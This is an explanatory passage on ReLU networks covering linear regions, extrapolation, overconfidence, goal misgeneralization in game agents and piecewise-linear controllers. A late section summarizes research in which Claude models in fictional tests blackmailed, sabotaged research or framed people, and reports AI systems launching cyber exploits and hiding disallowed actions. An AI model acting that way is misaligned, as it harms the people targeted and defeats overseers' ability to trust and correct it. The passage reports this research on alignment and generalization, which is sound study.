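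Cohan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on four simulated robots that learn to run, walk or swim. They trained 18 designs of policy network, with 32 to 192 units in one to four hidden layers, for two million time steps each. To measure density, they joined the successive states of an agent's path with straight lines, counted the boundaries these lines crossed, and divided the count by both the length of the path and the number of units.

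Cohan and colleagues report the running robot, HalfCheetah, in most detail. The number of crossings along the finished policy's path rose by only about 50 percent during training. The density along the path the agent was taking at each stage fell, because that path grew longer as the agent learned to move. The finished policy's regions were about as dense along paths produced by random actions as along its own path. They conclude that the policy's complexity comes mainly from fine-tuning during learning, and that the function along its path becomes only slightly more complex.

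A lunar-landing task showed a similar gradual rise, and a second training algorithm showed the same pattern later in training. Networks that learned by copying an already trained policy showed no such rise. The networks were small and most of the tasks involved repetitive movement, so the results may differ for other agents. In these experiments, though, the density of regions alone was not enough to distinguish places where the policy performed well from places the task did not require it to visit.

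### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues hoped that regions would help explain what a network represents. They started from two problems with existing methods. First, single units often respond to unrelated things. One unit in an image classifier, for example, responded to both dog noses and metal poles. Second, directions in activation space, the usual alternative to single units, can change meaning with scale. When the researchers multiplied a hidden layer's values for a picture of a cougar by increasingly large factors, the classifier's answer changed to "cheetah", although the direction stayed the same.

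They proposed using groups of neighbouring regions ("polytopes") as the basic unit of meaning instead. Neighbouring regions usually differ only in whether one unit is on or off, so they tend to apply similar rules. The researchers tested three predictions of this proposal on an image classifier and, in part, on small language models.

The first prediction was that small regions of activation space would each have a single meaning. Most groups of nearby activations did, and grouping by activation pattern alone also worked. But most of the directions extracted for comparison also had single meanings, so this result gave little reason to prefer regions to directions.

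Another prediction was that there would be more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This held in the trained network but not in an untrained one. The difference was small, but it grew in later layers.

The prediction about scale was less successful. If a direction keeps its meaning only within the boundaries, the classifier's answer should change where boundaries are dense. Instead, the researchers found a dense shell of boundaries when they scaled activations down, and many changes of answer where boundaries were sparse when they scaled activations up.

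Black and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. The number of regions is enormous, and they had no way to break a description by regions into parts that people could understand separately. They also did not settle how to apply the idea to transformers, the networks behind most language models. They suggested combining regions with a search for a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

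Directions have remained central to the field. The 2026 survey of the linear representation hypothesis, described earlier, is organized around them, and Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the polytope paper, later argued that networks' internal features are almost linear.

### Checking a network region by region

Regions have a more secure use in verification, which means proving that a network has some property for every input in a given area. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that visits every region in the area by crossing from one to the next, much as AffineLens does. The rule within each region is linear, so standard methods can find the exact highest and lowest outputs there. Combining these results gives a guarantee for the whole area. The same method can find the smallest change that alters a classification, or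 check that raising one input never lowers the output.

The "exclusive or" network is small enough to do this by hand. No boundary crosses the square where x₁ and x₂ are both between 0.8 and 1.2, so the rule 2 − x₁ − x₂ holds throughout it and the output lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The answer is therefore "no" at all of the infinitely many points in the square. Around (1, 1), the slope has length √2 and the output must rise by 0.5 to change the answer, so the input must move by at least 0.5/√2, or about 0.35.

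Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with a trained network of 20 units, which has 91 regions in a square of inputs, and a two-layer network of 15 units, which has 41. In the worst case, the work doubles with each boundary that crosses the area. The method is therefore feasible for small areas and small networks, but generally not for checking a large network completely.

Verification also requires someone to state the property in terms of inputs and outputs, such as "the output stays below 1/2 in this square." To verify that "the agent is trying to reach the door," someone would first have to specify which actions in which mazes count for or against it.

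The shapes of the regions do not determine what a network does. Suppose a policy network's outputs drive a robot's motors, and an engineer reverses the sign of every weight and bias in the output layer. Every region keeps its shape, local complexity stays the same at every input, and every slope keeps its size, but each motor now receives the opposite command. If the network instead scores options and a program picks the one with the highest score, the same edit makes the program pick the option that the original network ranked last.

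## What the network does far from its training data

The shapes of the regions restrict a network only far from its training data, where it must continue in a straight line. The deflationary argument is that behaviour on new inputs should be simple and often wrong. How well the straight line supports this argument depends on how far from the data it begins, whether it is the right continuation, and whether inputs ever get that far out.

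### Every ray ends in a straight line

Start at an input p and move steadily in a direction v, so that the input after distance t is p + tv. The network has finitely many activation patterns, and the inputs that share a pattern form a convex set, so the ray cannot leave one of these sets and return to it later. It therefore visits each set at most once and stays in the last one forever. There the network applies a single rule, Ax + c, so

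f(p + tv) = A(p + tv) + c = (Ap + c) + t · Av,

which is a straight line in t. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for rays from the origin. Their proof covers any network with finitely many linear pieces, including convolutional networks.

The proof doesn't establish how far out the last region begins. In the "exclusive or" network, the ray from the origin through (1, 1) enters the last region at (1/2, 1/2). But if the ten-copy tent network receives x/10,000 instead of x, its output rises in a straight line until x is almost 10, then zigzags until x reaches 10,000. No one could tell this network from a straight line using only training examples between 0 and 1. Whether trained networks contain such distant creases depends on the training method.

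### How soon the line begins

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem about networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent to reduce squared error in the "kernel regime". In this regime the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights, and learns in infinitely small steps. Such a network makes the same predictions as kernel regression, an older method that adds up the training examples' influence, weighted by their similarity to the new input.

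An infinitely wide network can have infinitely many creases, so the argument about a last region no longer applies. Xu and colleagues instead consider the average slope over a stretch of length h that begins at distance t from the origin:

[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h.

As t grows, this slope approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. A likely reason is that few units switch on or off far out along a ray, so the line has few places left to bend. If a unit's weights and bias come from the same bell curve, the chance that it switches beyond distance t on a given ray is about 1/(πt), or roughly 3 percent at t = 10.

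The predictions of finite networks also straightened quickly in experiments. Xu and colleagues trained networks on simple curved functions, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each combination, they sampled the predictions along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training data and moving outwards, and measured how well a straight line fitted them. More than 96 percent of the results scored above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit, so the "always" in the paper's main text is too strong. A true parabola sampled over the same distances would score about 0.96, so the predictions were clearly straighter than a parabola, though not necessarily perfectly straight.

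The straight-line theorem applies as inputs move far from the origin, and an input can be far from the training data without being far from the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) studies such a case, with training data extremely far from the origin and a new input near it. In the kernel regime, the prediction there follows a quadratic curve instead of a line. When biases are small, many creases pass near the origin, and in an infinitely wide network they can blend into a smooth bend.

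### When the straight line is right

A straight continuation is correct if the target is also straight. Xu and colleagues trained networks on inputs up to 1 and tested them on inputs up to 10. The networks failed on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots, but did well on linear functions under many settings. They also matched the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is straight along every ray from the origin, but only under suitable settings.

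Even a linear target requires varied training data. In the kernel regime, Xu and colleagues proved that a network with d inputs can learn a linear target exactly from 2d well-chosen examples, one on each side of the origin along d perpendicular directions. They also proved that the network approaches the target as the number of examples grows, provided the examples cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or allowed some inputs only positive values, errors outside the training range were much larger. Both sides of the origin are needed because the ReLUs max(0, x) and max(0, −x) contribute separate slopes, so examples with positive x need not determine the network's output when x is negative.

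The success with linear targets can extend to nonlinear problems when other parts of a system handle the nonlinearity. Xu and colleagues also studied graph neural networks, which apply small networks to the connections in a graph and combine the results. The shortest distance to a node is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the distance to the neighbour plus the length of the connecting link. If the designer builds this minimum into the architecture, the small network only has to learn a sum. Such networks, trained on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes, could predict shortest distances well on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes and with longer links than in training. In a similar test with orbiting stars, networks failed on unfamiliar masses and distances until the researchers supplied an input based on the formula for gravity, which made the remaining task more nearly linear.

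### Learning x² between −3 and 3

Suppose a network learns x² from examples between −3 and 3 and then receives x = 6. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so continuing at that slope gives 9 + 6 × 3 = 27, but the right answer is 36. The continuation follows the line 6x − 9, and its shortfall is

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)².

Doubling the distance past the data therefore quadruples the error.

In *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, Hanin (2021) showed how certain networks with one input, one hidden layer and an extra linear term continue beyond their training data. Among those that pass through every training point, the ones with the smallest weights extend the line through the last two points. For points on y = x² spaced h apart and ending at x = 3, that line's slope is (9 − (3 − h)²)/h = 6 − h, so the prediction at x = 6 is 27 − 3h, or 26.7 when h = 0.1. Gradient descent with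 a very weak penalty on large weights plausibly finds such a network, but Hanin does not prove this.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three networks on this task, each with one hidden layer of 64 units but with a different activation function. All three fitted x² almost perfectly between −3 and 3, and all three departed from it just outside:

- The ReLU network continued at roughly its final slope, as in the calculation above.
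- The sigmoid network levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A sigmoid is an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends, so a weighted sum of sigmoids must flatten too.
- The GELU network followed x² more closely than the other two out to ±6, but eventually grew in a straight line on both sides. At x = 200 and x = −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the right answer is 40,000.

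GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. A single GELU unit grows on one side and approaches zero on the other, but a network can grow on both sides because units with negative input weights grow in the opposite direction from units with positive ones. A network that fits a symmetrical curve usually has both kinds. This network had 34 units with positive weights and 30 with negative ones. Rocha and colleagues found growth on both sides in 14 of 15 trained GELU networks. In the exception, every input weight had ended up positive. Smooth networks don't have exact linear pieces, but these measurements show that they can still grow in a straight line.

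Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for a network to extrapolate correctly. First, the network must be able to represent the target function, which for a ReLU network means the function must be piecewise linear. Second, the training data must be enough to identify that function, so they must cover every bend. The function |x| meets both conditions if the training range extends to both sides of zero. A sawtooth with fifty teeth meets only the first condition if the training data cover just three of them, because the locations of the other bends can't be inferred from the data.

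These conditions explain why networks fail to extrapolate x² and can succeed with |x|, but meeting them doesn't guarantee success. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, some networks failed to extrapolate |x| even though the training data included its only bend. Training must also find the right function among the many that fit the data. "Correctly" here means exactly and at any distance, so a network can fall short of that and still be accurate enough for practical purposes a short way past its data, as the GELU network was.

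Networks also fail in this way in scientific prediction. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) tests whether models fitted on one side of a phase transition, such as the change from liquid to solid, can predict the other side. Standard networks with GELU or tanh activations (tanh is another S-shaped function) could fit the first side to numerical precision but failed to extrapolate across the transitions in the paper's datasets. Variants built from sine waves also failed, so replacing straight lines with another fixed pattern does not always solve the problem.

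### Confidence far from the data

A classifier gives each class a score and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes, the probability of the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores. Only the difference between them matters. In the last region along a ray, both scores are straight lines in t, so their difference is too. Unless the lines are parallel, the difference grows without limit and the probability of one class approaches 1.

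The "exclusive or" network shows how quickly confidence can grow away from the training data. Suppose its output f is the score for "yes", and "no" has a constant score of 1/2. At the point (t, t), for t of at least 1/2, f is 2 − 2t, so the score for "no" minus the score for "yes" is 2t − 1.5. The probability of "no" is 62 percent at (1, 1), about 99 percent at (3, 3), and within one hundred-millionth of certainty at (10, 10). The task is defined only at four corners, which don't justify the answer "no" at (10, 10), let alone certainty about it.

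Hein and colleagues proved the general result for any number of classes and almost every direction from the origin, provided that no region's rule gives two classes exactly the same slopes. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but the network still approaches certainty, only farther from the origin. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each unit responds only near one stored point, so all the scores approach zero far from the data and the classes become equally likely.

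Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a classifier was 99.9 percent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 29 for three networks trained on colour images. Most of the scaled images were invalid because their pixel values exceeded the fixed maximum. When the researchers cut the values back to the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95 percent confident on at least 98 percent of the images. The theorem cannot explain the networks' confidence on these extreme but valid images, because it doesn't apply within a fixed range.

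Checking whether several networks agree may not reveal the problem either. Rocha and colleagues trained a group of ReLU networks on a function that falls with the square of the distance from the origin. Beyond the training data, the networks' disagreement was only 9 percent as large as their error, because they all extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

### Drift towards a constant

Other experiments found nearly the opposite. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on inputs increasingly unlike their training data, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs, and sketches given to a network trained on photographs. Predictions tended to drift towards one constant answer, usually close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. That guess is the frequency of each class in the training data for a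 classifier, and the average of the training answers for a network trained to predict a number by reducing squared error. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers.

To explain this behavior, Kang and colleagues measured the activations inside the networks. Training had made the later layers sensitive mainly to a few directions in activation space, and activations from unfamiliar inputs matched those directions less well. A layer that multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 0, for example, passes nothing on from (0, 1). The signal from unfamiliar inputs therefore shrank from layer to layer until the biases, which don't depend on the input, largely determined the output. The output computed from the biases alone was close to the best constant answer.

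Kang and colleagues report exceptions to this drift. Adversarial examples strengthened the internal signal and moved predictions away from the constant. A network that estimates age from photographs drifted towards the constant when the faces were blurred, but gave increasingly high ages when they were speckled with noise, possibly because it treated rough texture as wrinkles. The confident answers that Hein and colleagues obtained from noise are another exception, though the researchers had searched for a brightness that produced such answers.

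The loss function determines whether the constant answer is safe. Kang and colleagues considered a task with ten classes in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining to answer earns 0. Naming any class without seeing the image has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network trained to predict these rewards should drift towards declining. In their tests, it declined more often as images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in its training.

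### Large inputs and unfamiliar inputs

The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different ways of leaving the training data. The straight-line results concern inputs whose numbers grow without limit, while the experiments on drift use unfamiliar inputs whose numbers stay within a fixed range. The theorem Kang and colleagues offer in support of their explanation assumes that every input has a length of at most 1. Without that limit, predictions could grow. The networks in the theorem have no biases in their hidden layers, so multiplying an input by ten multiplies the signal in every layer by ten.

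Bounded outputs are also part of the explanation. A softmax probability cannot exceed 1 however large the scores become, so a classifier cannot diverge as the x² network does. But bounded outputs alone don't produce drift towards the class frequencies, since the classifiers in Hein and colleagues' theorem have them too and approach certainty instead.

Normalization can prevent unlimited growth even when the output is an ordinary number. Layer normalization takes the values in a layer, subtracts their average and divides by their spread. The values (1, 2, 6) and (10, 20, 60) therefore become the same three numbers. Suppose that far along a ray the values entering this step are p + tq. As t grows, p matters less and less, and the normalized values approach those of q alone. If every later layer depends on the input only through these values, the network's output levels off. (Batch normalization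 usually has no such effect, because a finished network applies averages and spreads saved from training, which makes the step affine.)

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that if a network trained in the kernel regime has at least one layer normalization, its expected output is bounded over all inputs, whatever the training data. Without layer normalization, some training sets lead to unbounded growth. The proof depends on how the network was trained, because they also show that no single bound holds for all networks with layer normalization that fit the data equally well. In small experiments on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the normalized ones soon levelled off. Levelling off prevents extreme outputs but is wrong for the straight line,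 which the ordinary network can extrapolate correctly.

The drift can also occur without normalization. Kang and colleagues found similar internal changes in networks with layer normalization, with batch normalization and with neither, so the range of the inputs seems to matter as well. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization, but they point out that a network that drifts to a constant also fails to compute the target. They consider this failure more dangerous in some ways, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than an absurdly large one.

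The deflationary argument therefore holds for unnormalized networks whose numerical inputs and outputs can both grow without limit. Far enough along any ray, such a network applies one linear rule, so it can be right there only if the task requires a linear rule. If a task requires the output to rise and fall repeatedly as a sensor reading grows, the network must eventually fail, however well it did in training. But the argument depends on the reading continuing to grow, so it does not cover unfamiliar inputs within the normal range, such as the blue door in the maze.

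## Why the straight-line result does not settle how goals generalize

A ReLU network's output has to follow a straight line only when its inputs keep growing. Worries about goals mostly concern out-of-distribution inputs that combine familiar values in unfamiliar ways, like the blue door in the maze. An agent's skills still work on these inputs, but it is unclear what goal it will use them to pursue.

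### Most new inputs lie outside the training data

A defender of the deflationary argument might reply that a network merely interpolates within the normal range, filling the gaps between its training examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tested this idea using the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the examples. For points in a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The paper defines a network as interpolating when a new input falls inside the hull and extrapolating when it falls outside.

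In a space with many dimensions, nearly every new input falls outside the convex hull of the training data. An input is outside if it is more extreme than every training example in just one direction, and there are many directions. For example, take images whose pixels are all pure black or pure white. Averaging different images gives grey wherever they differ, so no average of the training images can reproduce a new black-and-white image. Every new image therefore lies outside the hull, even if it differs from a training image by only one pixel.

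Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N earlier points approaches 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and 1 if N is above it. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. The researchers found a similar pattern in real images. They used a trained network to turn photographs into lists of 512 numbers, then kept only a few of those numbers, chosen at random. With a million training photographs, 90 percent of test photographs fell inside the hull when they kept 10 numbers, 26 percent with 20, and 1 percent with 30.

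Ordinary new photographs usually fall outside the convex hull of the training images' pixel values, so image classifiers do not only interpolate in this sense, yet they work well. The result is different inside the network. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the activity of networks' last hidden layers and found that a few dimensions captured it, with better models needing fewer. Most test examples were inside the hull in that smaller space. But Bonnasse-Gahot also argues that being inside the hull is not what matters. A faint blend of two training photographs is inside the hull of the pixel values, even though it looks like nothing a camera would produce.

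Leaving the convex hull of the training data also doesn't take an input anywhere near the region where the network must continue in a straight line. For example, all black-and-white images, old and new, are corners of the same cube, so the new ones are no farther from its center than the old ones.

### On a finite set of inputs, any behaviour is possible

Digital inputs come from a finite list. An 8-bit pixel has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ greyscale images of 784 pixels, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A continuous piecewise linear function can match any rule on such a list.

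To see this, treat an image's pixels as the digits of one enormous number in base 256. That number is a weighted sum of the pixels, and no two images share it. Now plot the desired output against the number and connect the dots with straight lines. If the m images have numbers s₁ < s₂ < … < s_m, the first output is y₁, and k_i is the slope between dots i and i + 1, then the zigzag is

g(s) = y₁ + k₁·ReLU(s − s₁) + (k₂ − k₁)·ReLU(s − s₂) + … + (k_{m−1} − k_{m−2})·ReLU(s − s_{m−1}).

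This function is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m − 1 units. It could send an agent to the coin in every image, to the exit in every image, or to the coin in every image except one. Continuity rules out nothing, because no image lies between two neighbouring dots. The function continues in a straight line past the last dot, but there are no images there either.

Being piecewise linear therefore excludes no behaviour on these inputs, but a network's size excludes most behaviours. The construction above needs about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ units. A network with ten million constants of 32 bits each has at most 2^320,000,000 possible settings, while there are roughly 2 to the power of 10¹⁸⁸⁸ ways to answer "yes" or "no" to every image, so the network cannot represent almost any of these rules. The same count applies to networks with smooth activation functions. Most of the rules it excludes have no pattern,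 and it gives no reason to think that a network can learn "go to the coin" but not "go to the exit". If a network can represent both, training determines which one it learns.

### A coin and an exit

Suppose the positions in a video game level run from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. A network receives the position c of a coin and the position w of the exit, and outputs the place where the agent should go. In every training level the coin lies at the exit, so c = w, and the right answer is that shared position. The simplest candidates have just one linear piece:

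f = a·c + (1 − a)·w.

Every value of a fits the training levels perfectly. With a = 1 the agent always goes to the coin, and with a = 0 it always goes to the exit. In a new level with c = 0.2 and w = 0.9, the first rule gives 0.2 and the second gives 0.9, even though both inputs are well within the normal range.

Gradient descent favors one of these rules. The network computes f = p·c + q·w, with both weights starting at zero. Each training step reduces the squared error by changing p in proportion to c and q in proportion to w. Since c = w in training, the weights always change by the same amount and both end at 1/2. This is the least-norm solution, the one with the smallest p² + q² among all those that fit. It sends the agent to 0.55, where there is neither a coin nor an exit.

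Suppose an engineer doubles the scale of the exit's input, so the network receives 2w instead of w. Each training step then changes q twice as much as p, and training ends at p = 1/5 and q = 2/5. The result is f = 0.2c + 0.8w, which sends the agent to 0.76. With a factor of 10, the agent goes to 0.89, almost at the exit. The levels, the right answers and the number of linear pieces are the same in all three cases.

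The starting weights matter too. If the agent has already learned to follow coins, with p = 1 and q = 0, it makes no errors on the ambiguous levels, so training does not change the weights. The agent still goes to the coin at 0.2.

These differences come from implicit bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Creases allow even more rules that fit the training levels. For example, c + ReLU(w − c) equals the larger of c and w, so it also fits every training level, and it sends the agent to whichever object is farther right. Among the one-piece rules, a single extra level can be enough to rule out all but one. If c = 0.3, w = 1 and the right answer is 0.3, only p = 1, q = 0 fits both this level and the others.

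### Bias in larger networks

The same dependence on training appears in networks with many pieces. Hanin's theorem about one-input networks with the smallest weights describes their behaviour between data points as well as beyond them. The data bend upwards at a point where the slope increases, and downwards where it decreases. Between neighbouring points where the data bend in opposite directions, the network must be straight. If the data bend upwards at both points, the network may curve between them, but only below the straight line joining them.

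Small weights limit the network's possible errors. If the slope of the target function never exceeds L, and the network fits m evenly spaced examples between 0 and 1, its error in that range is at most 2L/m. With L = 1 and 100 examples, that is 0.02. Another ReLU network could pass through the same 100 points with a spike of any height between two of them. Both networks are piecewise linear, so the guarantee depends on the small weights.

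ReLU networks tend to fit data with simple functions, a tendency called the simplicity bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed this bias by changing the activation function. Each of their training images placed a handwritten digit next to a colour photograph, and either one was enough to predict the class. In the test images, only one of the two was informative. An ordinary ReLU network had relied entirely on the digits, and it did no better than guessing when only the photograph was informative. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity bias.

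They then searched for activation functions that would make the network rely more on one half of the image or the other. Each function's graph was made of straight segments between about 50 points, so a network built from these functions is still piecewise linear. With one function the network relied more on the photographs, and with another it relied more on the digits, although the layers and training images were the same.

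The search used information from outside the ambiguous training set, because the researchers scored each candidate on images where only the desired half was informative. The effect also faded after enough training, and the networks again relied mainly on the simpler features, so the length of training matters as well as the activation function.

### Agents that ran past the coin

The coin example simplifies an experiment in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

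This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent behaves competently on new inputs but pursues something other than what the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly. Their formal definition requires that the reward be low and that pursuit of some goal explain the agent's path better than a fixed set of reactions does. When they applied this definition to scripted paths through a grid, the probability that the path came from a goal-seeker was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old location and only 0.07 for a path that imitated a failure of capability.

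The researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable to find out what the CoinRun agent was heading for. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions generalized differently, even though they shared most of their layers and learned from the same levels.

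In a related experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then faced a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so it generalized by colour rather than shape. In another maze, keys opened chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. An agent trained with twice as many chests as keys kept collecting keys it didn't need when it was tested with more keys than chests.

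Much as the coin example suggests, Langosco and colleagues attribute these results to training levels that fit more than one goal and to biases in the network and training method that favour one of them. They also say their results do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent can run competently to the wrong place without searching internally for a way to get there.

More varied training often helps. In the same experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level could then find coins anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues had less success with a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, always lay near the upper right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared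 over a fairly large area.

Rare counterexamples may not be enough because they hardly affect average reward. If the coin is away from the exit in one level out of 1,000, and every level offers the same reward, an agent that always runs to the exit loses at most a thousandth of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training which only approximately maximizes average reward can still produce such an agent. It proposes minimizing worst-case regret instead, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward. An exit-seeking agent has high regret in levels where the coin is away from the exit, however rare they are, and the paper proves that approximately minimizing worst-case regret prevents the failure.

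A different learning method can also change which goal the agent pursues. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using an "algorithm for concept extrapolation" went for the coin after training on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent also kept learning in the test levels, without reward, so both the data and the method differed in this comparison.

More recently, researchers have tried to predict which goal will emerge. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on another object. They offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and recorded its choices. They used each agent's choices on some of the pairs to score every object, and predicted that the agent would choose the higher-scoring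 object more often. This was right for about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back, although training had never required a consistent ranking.

Here shape usually guided the choice more than colour, the reverse of the preference for the yellow gem. The experiments used different objects and networks, and neither bias can be assumed to hold everywhere. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. If the two target objects shared a feature, the preference for it grew stronger and the agent learned less about the new feature. Similarly, an agent in the coin example that already follows coins learns nothing about exits. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

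Brown and Young then modelled this process with a few adjustable quantities, which change during simulated training in whatever way would earn more reward. The model predicted the agents' choices with good accuracy, including after kinds of training that the researchers had not used to fit it. Behaviour on unfamiliar combinations can therefore be partly predictable, but the prediction relied on the agent's training history.

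### How trained character carries over in language models

Similar questions arise for widely used language models. An unfamiliar situation reaches such a model as ordinary words in a new combination, so no input has to grow without limit. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how training affected the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model working on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

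Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the tests. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. They then used transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. Both sets of transcripts showed the AI declining to misbehave, but what the model learned from the second set carried over to the tests much better.

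Training also worked on situations quite different from the test, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these examples improved the model as much as tens of millions of tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate was 19 percent.

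Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the texts did not resemble the tests. Training on near-copies of the tests could make the results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The researchers don't fully understand why some methods carry over better to new situations, and they caution that their tests cover only a limited set of situations.

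*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives further evidence that corrections can carry over. In the study, AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced these failures on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten failures already had public tests for the agents to improve against, and a failure that nobody has described would not have such tests.

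These improvements have not ended misbehaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team now studies generalization directly and wants to use models' internal activity to predict how training will affect their behaviour.

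## Planning problems whose exact solution is piecewise linear

Nobody can write down exactly what the trained agents and language models above are pursuing. But in some planning problems the goal is a short formula, and mathematicians can work out the best action in every situation. These problems allow a direct test of the inference that a network cannot be an optimizer because it is piecewise linear.

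### One step towards a target

An object sits at position x on a line and should move to a target g. A controller chooses a push u between −1 and 1, which moves the object to x + u. The cost is

(x + u − g)² + u²,

where the first term penalizes the remaining distance and the second penalizes effort. Plotted against u, the cost is a parabola whose lowest point is at z = (g − x)/2, half the distance to the target. If z is between −1 and 1, it is the best push. If not, the best push is whichever limit is nearer to z, because a parabola rises steadily on both sides of its lowest point. The best push is therefore z clipped to the permitted range:

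u = −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1).

When z is below −1, both ReLUs are off and u = −1. When z is between −1 and 1, only the first is on and u = z. When z is above 1, both are on and u = −1 + (z + 1) − (z − 1) = 1.

A network with two hidden units and three linear pieces thus finds the best push for every position and every target. Suppose the object starts at 0, the target is 10, and the controller chooses a new push after each move. Nine pushes of 1 bring the object to 9, and each later push halves the remaining distance, to 9.5, 9.75 and so on. Changing the input g to −4 makes the same network send the object the other way. The straight-line continuation does no harm here either, because a full push is exactly right for any target more than 2 away.

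### Planning several steps ahead

One step hardly counts as planning, so suppose the controller has two pushes, and the second can be at most 1/2 in either direction because the battery is running down. With d = g − x for the distance to the target, the controller minimizes

(d − u₀ − u₁)² + u₀² + u₁².

Without limits on the pushes, the best plan is u₀ = u₁ = d/3. Once d exceeds 1.5, the second push stays at its limit of 1/2, and the best first push is (d − 1/2)/2 until it also reaches its limit.

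| Distance d | First push | Second push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | d/3 | d/3 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | d/2 − 1/4 | 1/2 |
| above 2.5 | 1 | 1/2 |

Negative distances give the mirror image. At d = 2 the first push is 0.75, whereas it would be 0.67 if the second push could also go up to 1. The first push makes up for a limit that applies only later. Four ReLU units compute it exactly:

u₀ = −1 + ½·ReLU(d + 2.5) − ⅙·ReLU(d + 1.5) + ⅙·ReLU(d − 1.5) − ½·ReLU(d − 2.5).

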